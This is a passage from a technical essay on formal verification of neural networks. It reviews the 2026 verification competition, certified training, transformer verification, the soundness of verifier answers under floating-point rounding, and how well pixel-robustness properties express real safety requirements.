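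The table's range for the vision transformers is calculated by subtraction. Subtracting α,β-CROWN's results on 21 of the 24 benchmarks from its totals leaves 207 proofs and no counterexamples for the other three: VGG16, the vision transformers and a simplified version of the object detector YOLO. These three have 290 instances, of which VGG16 and YOLO account for 90, so at least 117 of the proofs concern transformers. SuperSimple, the organisers' baseline that never splits a problem into cases, proved 8 of the 290.

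### Unstable neurons, radius and layer types

Relusplitter, a program behind another of the benchmarks, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It does so by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Here is a simple example of how this can work. Suppose the input y of a neuron always lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU leaves it unchanged. A network can compute the same value as

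$$y=2+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2-y).$$

Both of the new neurons are unstable. If DeepPoly uses zero as their lower line, its upper bound on the whole expression is 1.5 + ½y. At y = 1, this bound is 2, but the true value is 1. A verifier that was exact on the original network now has to remove an error on the altered one. This benchmark has 120 instances, which include both original and altered networks. SuperSimple settled 52 of them, and α,β-CROWN settled all 120.

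In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) give their verifier a second mode for networks with too many unstable neurons to analyze exactly. This mode samples inputs and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, but it can also make the property false. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from the research literature, with 100 images per classifier and up to an hour per query. At a radius of 0.012, or about 3/255, verifiers that run on graphics processors settled nearly all the queries about plain ReLU networks:

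| Dataset | Queries | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,500 | 2,180 | 128 | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 102 | 2,262 | 136 |

The verifiers settled slightly more of the CIFAR-10 queries than of the MNIST queries, though with far fewer proofs. The number of proofs alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well verification works on the two datasets. Each of the 2,262 counterexamples shows that the property being checked is false, so more computing power could not have turned it into a proof.

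The type of layer can matter more than any of these quantities. For MNIST networks with max-pooling, König's GPU verifiers settled only 128 of 400 queries. MN-BaB, ERAN's successor, settled none of the 1,200 queries about networks with tanh activations. VeriNet, which runs on a CPU, settled 556 of the 600 tanh queries on MNIST but none of the 600 on CIFAR-10. A verifier may therefore give no answer for a network that contains a layer it handles poorly, even if it can verify much larger networks of another kind.

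### The 2026 competition

The verification competition has taken place every year since 2020. In 2025 it ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and in 2026 it ranked 13 tools on 24. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, and an extended track added 245 in six benchmarks.

The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for "unknown", and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. These are the top six tools in the regular track, with SuperSimple for comparison:

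| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

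Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines mostly known techniques, and it settled only 56 fewer instances than a verifier that researchers have been improving for years.

α,β-CROWN settled 94 per cent of the instances and SuperSimple 46 per cent. These percentages depend heavily on one benchmark. The sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, supply almost a third of all instances. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of them and SuperSimple 823. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share falls slightly, to 91 per cent, but SuperSimple's falls to 32 per cent. Simple methods are therefore much further behind on the other benchmarks than the totals suggest.

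A tool can also score highly without proving any properties. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers where no tool proved a property, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points for finding 36 counterexamples in 45 instances.

### Selection, tuning and time limits

The 94 per cent comes from benchmarks that the participants helped choose, so it is not the chance that α,β-CROWN can verify an engineer's network. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it, and they have a reason to prefer benchmarks that their tools can read. Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators.

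Some of this selection makes the instances harder. For both the CIFAR-100 networks and the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that simple bounds could verify. For the transformers, it also removed most images with counterexamples, which it found by running an attack with 1,000 random starts on each image. The 83 or fewer undecided transformer instances therefore come from a set of difficult cases, and the undecided share of all images would be smaller.

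Tuning raises the competition figures, because teams see the benchmarks in advance and submit their own settings for each. A new user is more likely to keep the default settings, so König's study used them. On the plain ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN settled 1,828 of 2,500 queries, while BaDNB, another branch-and-bound verifier, settled 2,332. On MNIST the order was reversed, with 2,247 for α,β-CROWN and 1,188 for BaDNB. These tools date mostly from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the ranking is out of date, but the reversal suggests that a practitioner should try several verifiers before concluding that a property cannot be verified.

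NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, came fourth. SuperSimple's developer meant it partly to show what someone without expertise or powerful hardware could achieve, and it ran on a machine without a graphics processor. An inexperienced user's results would probably fall between these two.

Time limits, on the other hand, can make verifiers look less capable than they are. The transformer and CIFAR-100 instances allow 100 seconds each and the sentence classifiers 20, because the limits for a whole benchmark should not add up to more than six hours. A manufacturer seeking certification could let a verifier run for days on one important property. However, the work can double with each further neuron that needs splitting, so a thousand times as much computation may handle only about ten more neurons.

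### Certified training and its cost

The most effective way to make a network verifiable is to train it for that purpose. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on the training images. Certified training includes a bound on the worst loss anywhere in the box around each image. A common version works like this:

1. Pass the box through the network using interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound on each class's score.
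2. Assume the worst combination, with the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible score for every other class.
3. Compute the loss for these scores and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The training pushes the network towards weights for which interval bounds are tight. This also restricts what the network can learn, so newer methods mix the bound with a loss that is easier to reduce. The method behind the strongest networks in the 2026 competition, MTL-IBP, uses

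$$L=(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\kappa\,L_{\text{bound}},$$

where L_attack is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, L_bound is the loss from step 3, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. A small κ favours accuracy, and a large κ favours provability.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six such networks, which he described as state of the art, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. He allowed 1,000 seconds per image:

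| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

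The CNN-7 trained for a radius of 8/255 correctly classifies just over 57 per cent of unaltered photographs, while conventional CIFAR-10 classifiers get well over 90 per cent right. The same design gets about 83 per cent right when trained for a radius of 2/255, so most of the loss comes from training for robustness at the larger radius.

Training for verification also doesn't guarantee quick answers. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 reached the time limit, and those took nearly 35 days of computing. The timeouts leave some comparisons unresolved, including whether the wide network or the ordinary CNN-7 is robust on more images at 2/255. The wide network has the lower certified accuracy but more than twice as many timeouts. If every property that timed out is true, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.61 per cent, and that of the CNN-7 would rise to 72.62 per cent.

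The competition used 60 of these queries, 18 of which had timed out in Kaulen's run. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, and SuperSimple settled 11, all with counterexamples.

### Transformers and language models

Today's language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each as a list of numbers. From each token, it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them weighted sums. The output for token i is a mixture of all the values:

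$$\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m}} .$$

In a ReLU network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values, and all of these depend on the input. Suppose a query and a key both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product x² lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1 because it does not track that the two factors are equal. The softmax fraction adds to the difficulty because each attention weight aᵢⱼ depends on every token.

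DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues, was an early abstract-interpretation method for transformers, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023). More recent papers on transformer verification include *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026).

The competition's vision transformers show how much researchers still simplify such networks to verify them. They have two or three layers with three attention heads (separate copies of the attention operation) and divide a CIFAR-10 image into only 4 or 16 patches. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales values according to the current input, with a version that uses fixed numbers after training. The two networks classify about 60 and 62 per cent of images correctly.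 α,β-CROWN's proofs cover changes of up to 1/255 in each input value.

Verifiers can handle larger transformers when few inputs vary. Some of the networks in the competition's image-generator benchmark contain vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the benchmark's 21 instances. Each network produces a picture of a vehicle from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle, and then uses the picture to estimate that distance. The verifier checks that the estimate stays within a given margin of the requested distance. The proofs cover small ranges of the five numbers.

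For text, a proof may cover only a small part of the system. The safeNLP benchmark has two classifiers, one for users who ask whether they are talking to a robot and one for medical queries. A language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network only classifies that list. To define each region to verify, the designers generated variants of a sentence by changing characters and words or by having another language model rephrase it, then drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. A proof therefore does not cover Sentence-BERT, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box. Even for these small classifiers, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although some of them may not correspond to any sentence.

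*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies a narrower property inside a language model, which is that the token to which an attention head gives most weight stays the same for all inputs in a region. To bound the products of queries and keys, it uses shapes that are like zonotopes but can also contain products of error terms, so they can represent x² exactly in the example above. The reported experiment covers the first layer of BERT-tiny, a two-layer model with about 4 million parameters, and uses three sets of five paraphrased sentences. The method's rules are also meant for models on the scale of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 normalises its values before it computes queries and keys, so the method must approximate even the products of queries and keys there.

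Attention networks can also be designed to make proof easy. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) builds such networks as test problems with known answers. It makes the gaps between attention scores so large that no permitted change can alter which token scores highest. It then bounds how much the output can change and sets a margin larger than that bound. Attention therefore does not rule out proof in principle, but trained models are not designed to have such gaps.

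*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) considers properties written in PCTL, a logic for statements about probability over time, such as "the output contains a given word within ten steps with a probability of at most 1 per cent". Such a result concerns the text a model generates, so it does not replace a proof over a region of inputs. Ladner and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on ZonoGPT, described in its title as a step "towards" an abstract domain for large GPT models.

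The networks verified so far are much smaller than the language models that people use. Companies generally do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models, but Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 200,000 times as many as BERT-tiny. Parameter counts alone can mislead, but Kimi K2 is also larger in other respects, with 61 layers, 64 attention heads per layer, and inputs of up to many thousands of tokens. For a deployed model of this kind, premise 1 currently fails for any property that involves the whole network and a substantial region of inputs.

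### The claimed limit of a few thousand neurons

*Bounding the Black Box* puts the limit much lower, at a few thousand neurons. NP-completeness does not imply such a limit, and GPUPoly had already exceeded it by 2020, with proofs for a normally trained network of 88,000 neurons and for a network of 967,000 neurons trained with certified training.

A verifier can also fail to reach an answer on a network below the supposed limit. The networks in the competition's CORA benchmark have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, 1,750 in total. Given about 30 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN left 28 of the 180 undecided.

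When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties on networks of 300 neurons, using early exact solvers, queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

*Bounding the Black Box* also mentions an exact method, Exact Count, that timed out after 24 hours on networks only slightly larger than those of ACAS Xu. Exact Count calculates what share of a region violates the property. This is harder than verification because it has to measure all the violating parts of the region, whereas a verifier can stop at the first counterexample. The timeouts therefore do not show that a verifier would have failed on the same networks.

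The paper's other objection is that verifiers need access to a network's weights, which the owners of commercial models rarely give to outsiders. This is an obstacle for an independent auditor, but it matters less in certification, where the applicant has usually built the network or can require its supplier to run the verifier.

An applicant cannot tell from the number of neurons whether premise 1 holds, and has to try verifiers on the actual network and property. Premise 1 already holds for some aviation networks. Collins Aerospace contributed three convolutional networks, with up to 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs, that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Seven of the 13 tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17.

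## Whether the answer "verified" can be trusted

Eight verifiers agreed on the 45 proofs about the Collins Aerospace networks, so a bug in one tool is unlikely to explain them. But all eight read the same network files, and none checked the program that would run on an aircraft. Premise 2 requires that "verified" be true of that program. The premise fails if the method's mathematics is wrong, the verifier's code implements the method incorrectly, or the deployed network computes something different from the network in the file.

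### Errors in the mathematics

A bounding rule has to hold for every possible input range. DeepPoly's upper line for an unstable neuron is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). If a designer mistakenly left out the l in the numerator, the rule would become y ≤ ux/(u − l). With l = −1, u = 1 and x = 1, the neuron's output is 1, but the faulty upper bound is 0.5. A verifier using this rule could report false properties as verified even if its code implemented the rule correctly.

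Such slips do get into print. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out one in a well-known proof that verification is NP-complete. One step in the proof is supposed to force an input x to be close to 0 or 1 by requiring

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\epsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\epsilon)\le\epsilon$$

for some small number ϵ. Every x between 0 and 1 meets this condition, including 0.5, where both terms are zero. They replace it with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, as in the earlier NP-completeness example, so the theorem survives.

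A computer can also check bounding rules. In *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, Avaljot Singh, Sarita and colleagues present a program that turns a rule into a logical formula. A solver then looks for values that break the rule. For the faulty upper line, it would look for l, u and x such that ReLU(x) is greater than ux/(u − l). If the solver shows that no values break a rule, the rule is sound for networks of any size. This check replaces a proof by hand for each new rule, but it does not show that a verifier's code applies the rule correctly.

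### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools in the regular track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Incorrect results | Where the incorrect results occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 on the sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on the sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
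| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on the sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 7 on distribution shift, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These figures combine false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or invalid. Only false proofs count against premise 2, since an invalid counterexample is a false alarm. Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that processes its counterexamples, which he has since fixed. This fits the results, because the organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. For the other tools, the published totals do not show how many of the errors were false proofs.

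A verifier can also prove the wrong property if it misreads the file that defines the property. The older version of the competition's property format had no precise syntax or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The 2026 competition introduced a version with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

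### Checking counterexamples

When two tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a counterexample. They run the network on the reported input and check whether the output breaks the property. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on every constraint, including the limits on the input, so contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input must lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The property holds, but an input of 1.00001 could pass as a counterexample if the tolerance was large enough.

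Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input has to meet its limits exactly. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports and recompute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program. If this output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that "proved" the property loses points. If it breaks the property only when the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that "proved" the property.

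The tolerance affected the results for an adaptive cruise control benchmark in the extended track. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The benchmark has only 50 instances, so at least one instance earned points both as proved and as refuted. Under the rules, this can happen only if the counterexample relied on the tolerance.

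ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, so its output does not exactly match that of the mathematical function most verifiers analyse. In a very close case, a counterexample that is valid in ONNX Runtime could therefore contradict a proof that is correct for the exact function.

### False proofs that nobody detects

A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so it can receive credit for answers it hasn't proved. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the network's largest and smallest outputs, and reports "verified" if the ones it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, since the search can miss a more extreme output. SobolBox still received credit for 204 proofs and had only two incorrect results.

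The scoring does not rule out guessing either. A correct answer gains 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so a guess raises the score on average if it has more than a 93.75 per cent chance of being counted as correct. A proof about an aircraft should meet a much higher standard.

ACT came tenth overall, but it received credit for proving all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. ACT may have a much better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The α,β-CROWN team warns that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because the team removed most images with known counterexamples.

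Benchmarks with known answers can reveal such errors. For the SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino turned 100 logical formulas into networks, using a construction like the one in the NP-completeness example. He generated 50 formulas that can be made true and 50 that cannot, so he knew in advance which properties had counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

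For SoundnessBench, the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples in two networks, as Zhou and colleagues had done. On the 60 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties, found 45 counterexamples and gave one incorrect result. Vibecheck also proved 14 properties and found only 39 counterexamples, but it scored higher because it gave no incorrect results.

The organisers have not yet used known answers to decide which results are correct. They plan to explore this for future competitions.

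### A verifier written by an AI coding agent

Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results, although an AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote most of it. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, mostly used the model Claude Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what it should do instead of writing the code oneself. Besides zonotopes, Vibecheck uses optimised slopes for linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and a branch-and-bound solver on a graphics processor.

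No other tool refuted any of Vibecheck's 1,947 proofs. This is good evidence that Vibecheck has no common, obvious bug, but weaker evidence that the code that produces the proofs is correct. When a verifier finds a counterexample by attack, it doesn't need to attempt a proof. The proof code is really tested only when the property is false and the attack fails, and few benchmarks contain many such cases. The same is true of handwritten verifiers.

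Vibecheck's results suggest that a clean competition record is weak evidence that people have checked a tool's code carefully. This matters for tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough to replace a manual check or a test. But if a team can build a competitive verifier in two months, an applicant could more easily check a result with a second, independently written tool. Two tools that use the same techniques may still share a mistake, so their agreement does not replace a check of the proof itself.

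### Proofs that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. The answer "verified" normally comes with nothing to check, so the user has to trust the whole verifier, which often includes a commercial solver. If the verifier also outputs its proof, the user can check the proof instead of trusting the verifier.

For proofs based on linear constraints, a list of multipliers is enough. Consider again the property that x₇ = x₅ + x₆ stays below 2.5 in the example network, in the case where x₃ and x₄ are both non-negative. In this case

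$$x_5=x_3,\qquad x_6=x_4,\qquad x_3=x_1+x_2,\qquad x_4=x_1-x_2,\qquad x_1\le 1 .$$

A counterexample would also have to satisfy x₅ + x₆ ≥ 2.5. The four equations turn this into 2x₁ ≥ 2.5, but multiplying x₁ ≤ 1 by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2. These imply 2.5 ≤ 2, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record the multipliers, which are 2 for x₁ ≤ 1 and 1 or −1 for the other constraints. A checker can then multiply the constraints by these numbers, add them up and confirm the contradiction without any search.

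Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. A verifier that splits a problem into cases can therefore record a list of multipliers for each case. The full proof that x₇ stays below 2.5 needs three lists, one for each final case in the earlier branch-and-bound table. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every input and that any relaxation is valid. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding errors in the verifier cannot make it accept a false proof.

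Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this kind of proof to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They report that on the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou almost always produced a proof and took only slightly longer. The main drawback is that proofs grow with the number of cases. The β values in α,β-CROWN are multipliers of the same kind, so similar records should be possible for its linear bounds. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs from every competitor as a longer-term goal.

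Another remedy is to prove the verifier's own code correct, which is easier if the method is simple. Suppose no class score can change by more than c times the distance between two inputs. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most 2c times that distance, so an input is robust within a distance r if its top score leads every other score by more than 2cr. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses this idea in a program written in Dafny, a language in which a computer checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The paper also shows that earlier, unverified programs of this type could wrongly report robustness. However, a single limit on how fast the scores can change is usually much looser than the bounds from branch and bound, unless training has kept that limit small.

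### How the order of additions changes a result

All these safeguards concern the network as a mathematical function. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. In the common 64-bit format, whole numbers above 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion, are no longer all available. The next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, and the usual rounding rule turns 2⁵³ + 1 back into 2⁵³. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but a computer can return 0:

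| Order of operations | Computed result | Interval that a sound verifier computes in this order |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 | [0, 2] |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

The verifier in the last column rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so both intervals contain the exact value. Suppose the property is that the sum is greater than 0. A verifier that adds in the second order will correctly prove this for the exact sum, but a program that adds in the first order will return 0 and violate the property.

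A neuron's weighted sum can have thousands of terms, and the file that describes the network does not necessarily specify the order in which they are added. A graphics processor adds many terms in parallel, in an order that can depend on the software library, the hardware or how many inputs it processes at once. In some systems, the order varies from one run to the next.

Rounding can also affect ordinary calculations with small numbers. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). Mathematically, its output never falls as x rises. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. The larger input gives a smaller output because the computer rounds the denominator up.

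### ERAN's claim and the deployed network

The SRI Lab claims that ERAN is sound under floating-point rounding, except in steps that use Gurobi. The claim rests on DeepZ and DeepPoly widening their bounds to allow for the verifier's own rounding, so that the bounds still contain the network's exact output. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that such bounds need not contain the output that a real computer produces. Their result does not contradict the SRI Lab's claim, which concerns the network computed in exact arithmetic.

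To test verifiers in practice, they modified a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on how the arithmetic was done. Two versions depended on the precision of the numbers and three on the order of additions. They ran the three order-dependent versions in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or a graphics processor, and batches of one or ten images. With one of the libraries on a graphics processor, one version classified 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in batches of ten but only 0.11 per cent when it processed them one at a time.

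They then ran ten verifier set-ups on 100 images. A set-up passed if it never reported a modified network as robust:

| Modified network | ERAN's DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and RefinePoly | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three set-ups of β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on precision | Failed | Failed |
| Depends on order, easiest to detect | Passed | Passed |
| Depends on order, harder | Passed | Failed |
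| Depends on order, hardest | Failed | Failed |

ERAN did better than the others on the third network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since its method doesn't guarantee such a result. They also included an earlier network, by Zombori and colleagues, that exploits numerical errors in the verifier itself. It misled RefinePoly, MIPVerify and MN-BaB, but not DeepZ or DeepPoly. This supports the SRI Lab's decision to exclude the solver from its claim.

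These tests show what someone could hide from a verifier, which matters if a manufacturer buys a network from a supplier it does not fully trust. They do not measure how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments, so the failures on that network concern an order of additions that is possible but nobody observed.

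Manino and colleagues tested networks that were not designed to mislead a verifier. They translated benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. At least one known counterexample still worked for 206 of the 208 properties, but none did for the other two. Such differences seem to be rare in these small networks. The test covered only false properties, so it does not show how many proofs would fail to hold for the C code.

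### Allowing for rounding on the device

The gap is easiest to close when the deployed program always adds in the same order. If the verifier uses that order and the same precision, interval arithmetic also bounds the computed result. A fixed program on an aircraft's processor comes closer to meeting these conditions than a shared graphics server does, but the verifier still has to match every detail of that program. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of decimal or binary places, is another option because its rounding error is easier to limit.

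If the order is unknown, Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard. A verifier does not need the worst order, however, only a safe limit on the error. By a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n numbers in any order with normal rounding gives an error of at most

$$(n-1)\,\eta\,\left(|x_1|+|x_2|+\dots+|x_n|\right),$$

where η is 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic and 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For the sum with 2⁵³, this allows an error of about 4, which covers the wrong result of 0. For 1,000 terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.006. A verifier could add such an allowance at every neuron. The allowances would grow from layer to layer and make the bounds looser, and they would not cover libraries that use a different formula, as some fast methods for convolutional layers do.

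### Analysing the C code itself

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. General software verifiers already analyse C programs using the rounding rules of real computers. To test whether these verifiers can handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program comes with a property to check, which is true in 450 cases and false in 462.

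They established the answers for functions of a single number by trying every possible 32-bit input, and they built other programs so that the answer was known in advance. For 125 of the true properties, however, they had to rely on proofs from neural network verifiers about the exact network, so a few of those answers may be wrong for the C code.

Eight software verifiers each had up to 900 seconds of processor time per program. On average, they gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and an incorrect one for 3 per cent, so roughly one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The largest networks in the benchmark are therefore still beyond these tools and serve as a target for improving them.

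One possible reason for the poor results was that many programs call functions from C's mathematical library, such as the exponential, and these functions behave slightly differently between implementations. Supplying the code for these functions improved the results only slightly. Most tools improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. The poor results are consistent with Astrée's success on aircraft software, because proving that a network always chooses the right class requires much more precise bounds than ruling out run-time errors such as division by zero.

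An applicant can split the task instead of verifying the whole property at the level of C code. A neural network verifier first proves that the exact margin is at least, say, 0.1 throughout the region. A separate analysis then shows that rounding on the device changes the margin by at most 0.01. Together, these prove that the running program's margin is at least 0.09, as long as both analyses are correct and the compiled program performs the operations that the second one assumes.

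## Whether a robustness property expresses a safety requirement

Suppose a car uses a camera and a classifier to recognise what is in front of it. The manufacturer picks 1,000 test images. For each one, a verifier proves that the classifier keeps giving the labelled class when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. Suppose also that the proofs hold for the code in the car, so premises 1 and 2 are met. All of the following can still happen:

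- The car meets an ordinary scene that isn't among the 1,000 images, and the classifier gets it wrong.
- Fog changes most pixels by far more than 2/255.
- A load has fallen off a lorry. It belongs to none of the classes, and the classifier has to choose one anyway.
- Someone gave a test image the wrong label, so the verifier has proved that the classifier repeats the mistake throughout the box.
- The classifier correctly recognises a stop sign in an advertisement, and the car brakes on a motorway.

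Premise 3 requires the proved property to express a safety requirement. Researchers have worked on most of these gaps, with very uneven results.

### Physical changes instead of pixel changes

A pixel box contains every image made by changing each pixel independently by up to the same small amount. When a camera moves slightly, pixels at the edges of objects can change a great deal while those on a plain wall hardly change, so even a small movement can produce an image outside the box. Most images inside the box contain noise that no camera would record.

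Semantic perturbations are changes with a physical meaning, such as a rotation, and ERAN's geometric proofs already covered some of them. Let I(t) be the image that the camera records after moving by t. The property is then

$$\text{for every } t\in[-r,r]:\quad f_y(I(t))>f_j(I(t))\text{ for every class } j\ne y .$$

The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 competition, applies this idea to indoor robots. Its designers can compute the view from any camera position using dense three-dimensional scans of rooms. Convolutional networks with up to 7.4 million parameters sort the views into 20 classes. The camera moves along one axis or turns about another. For the competition, the designers computed each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement and gave the verifiers the resulting box. The box contains every view along the way, so a proof is valid for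 the movement. Like a box around rotated images, it also contains many images that no camera position produces, so a counterexample may not be a real failure.

α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.00001 metres, a hundredth of a millimetre, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. At that radius, covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs, and they would apply to one scene and one camera angle. The box probably explains part of this. Over a longer movement, an edge pixel can take the colour of either of two objects, and the box then allows every mixture of the two at every edge.

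*TSS* (2020) uses sampling to certify robustness to image transformations such as translation. It certifies a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that an ordinary classifier gives most often when the image is randomly transformed. It estimates from samples how often the top class and its closest rival occur, allows for sampling error, and calculates which transformations cannot change the answer. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, so the car would have to run that classifier.

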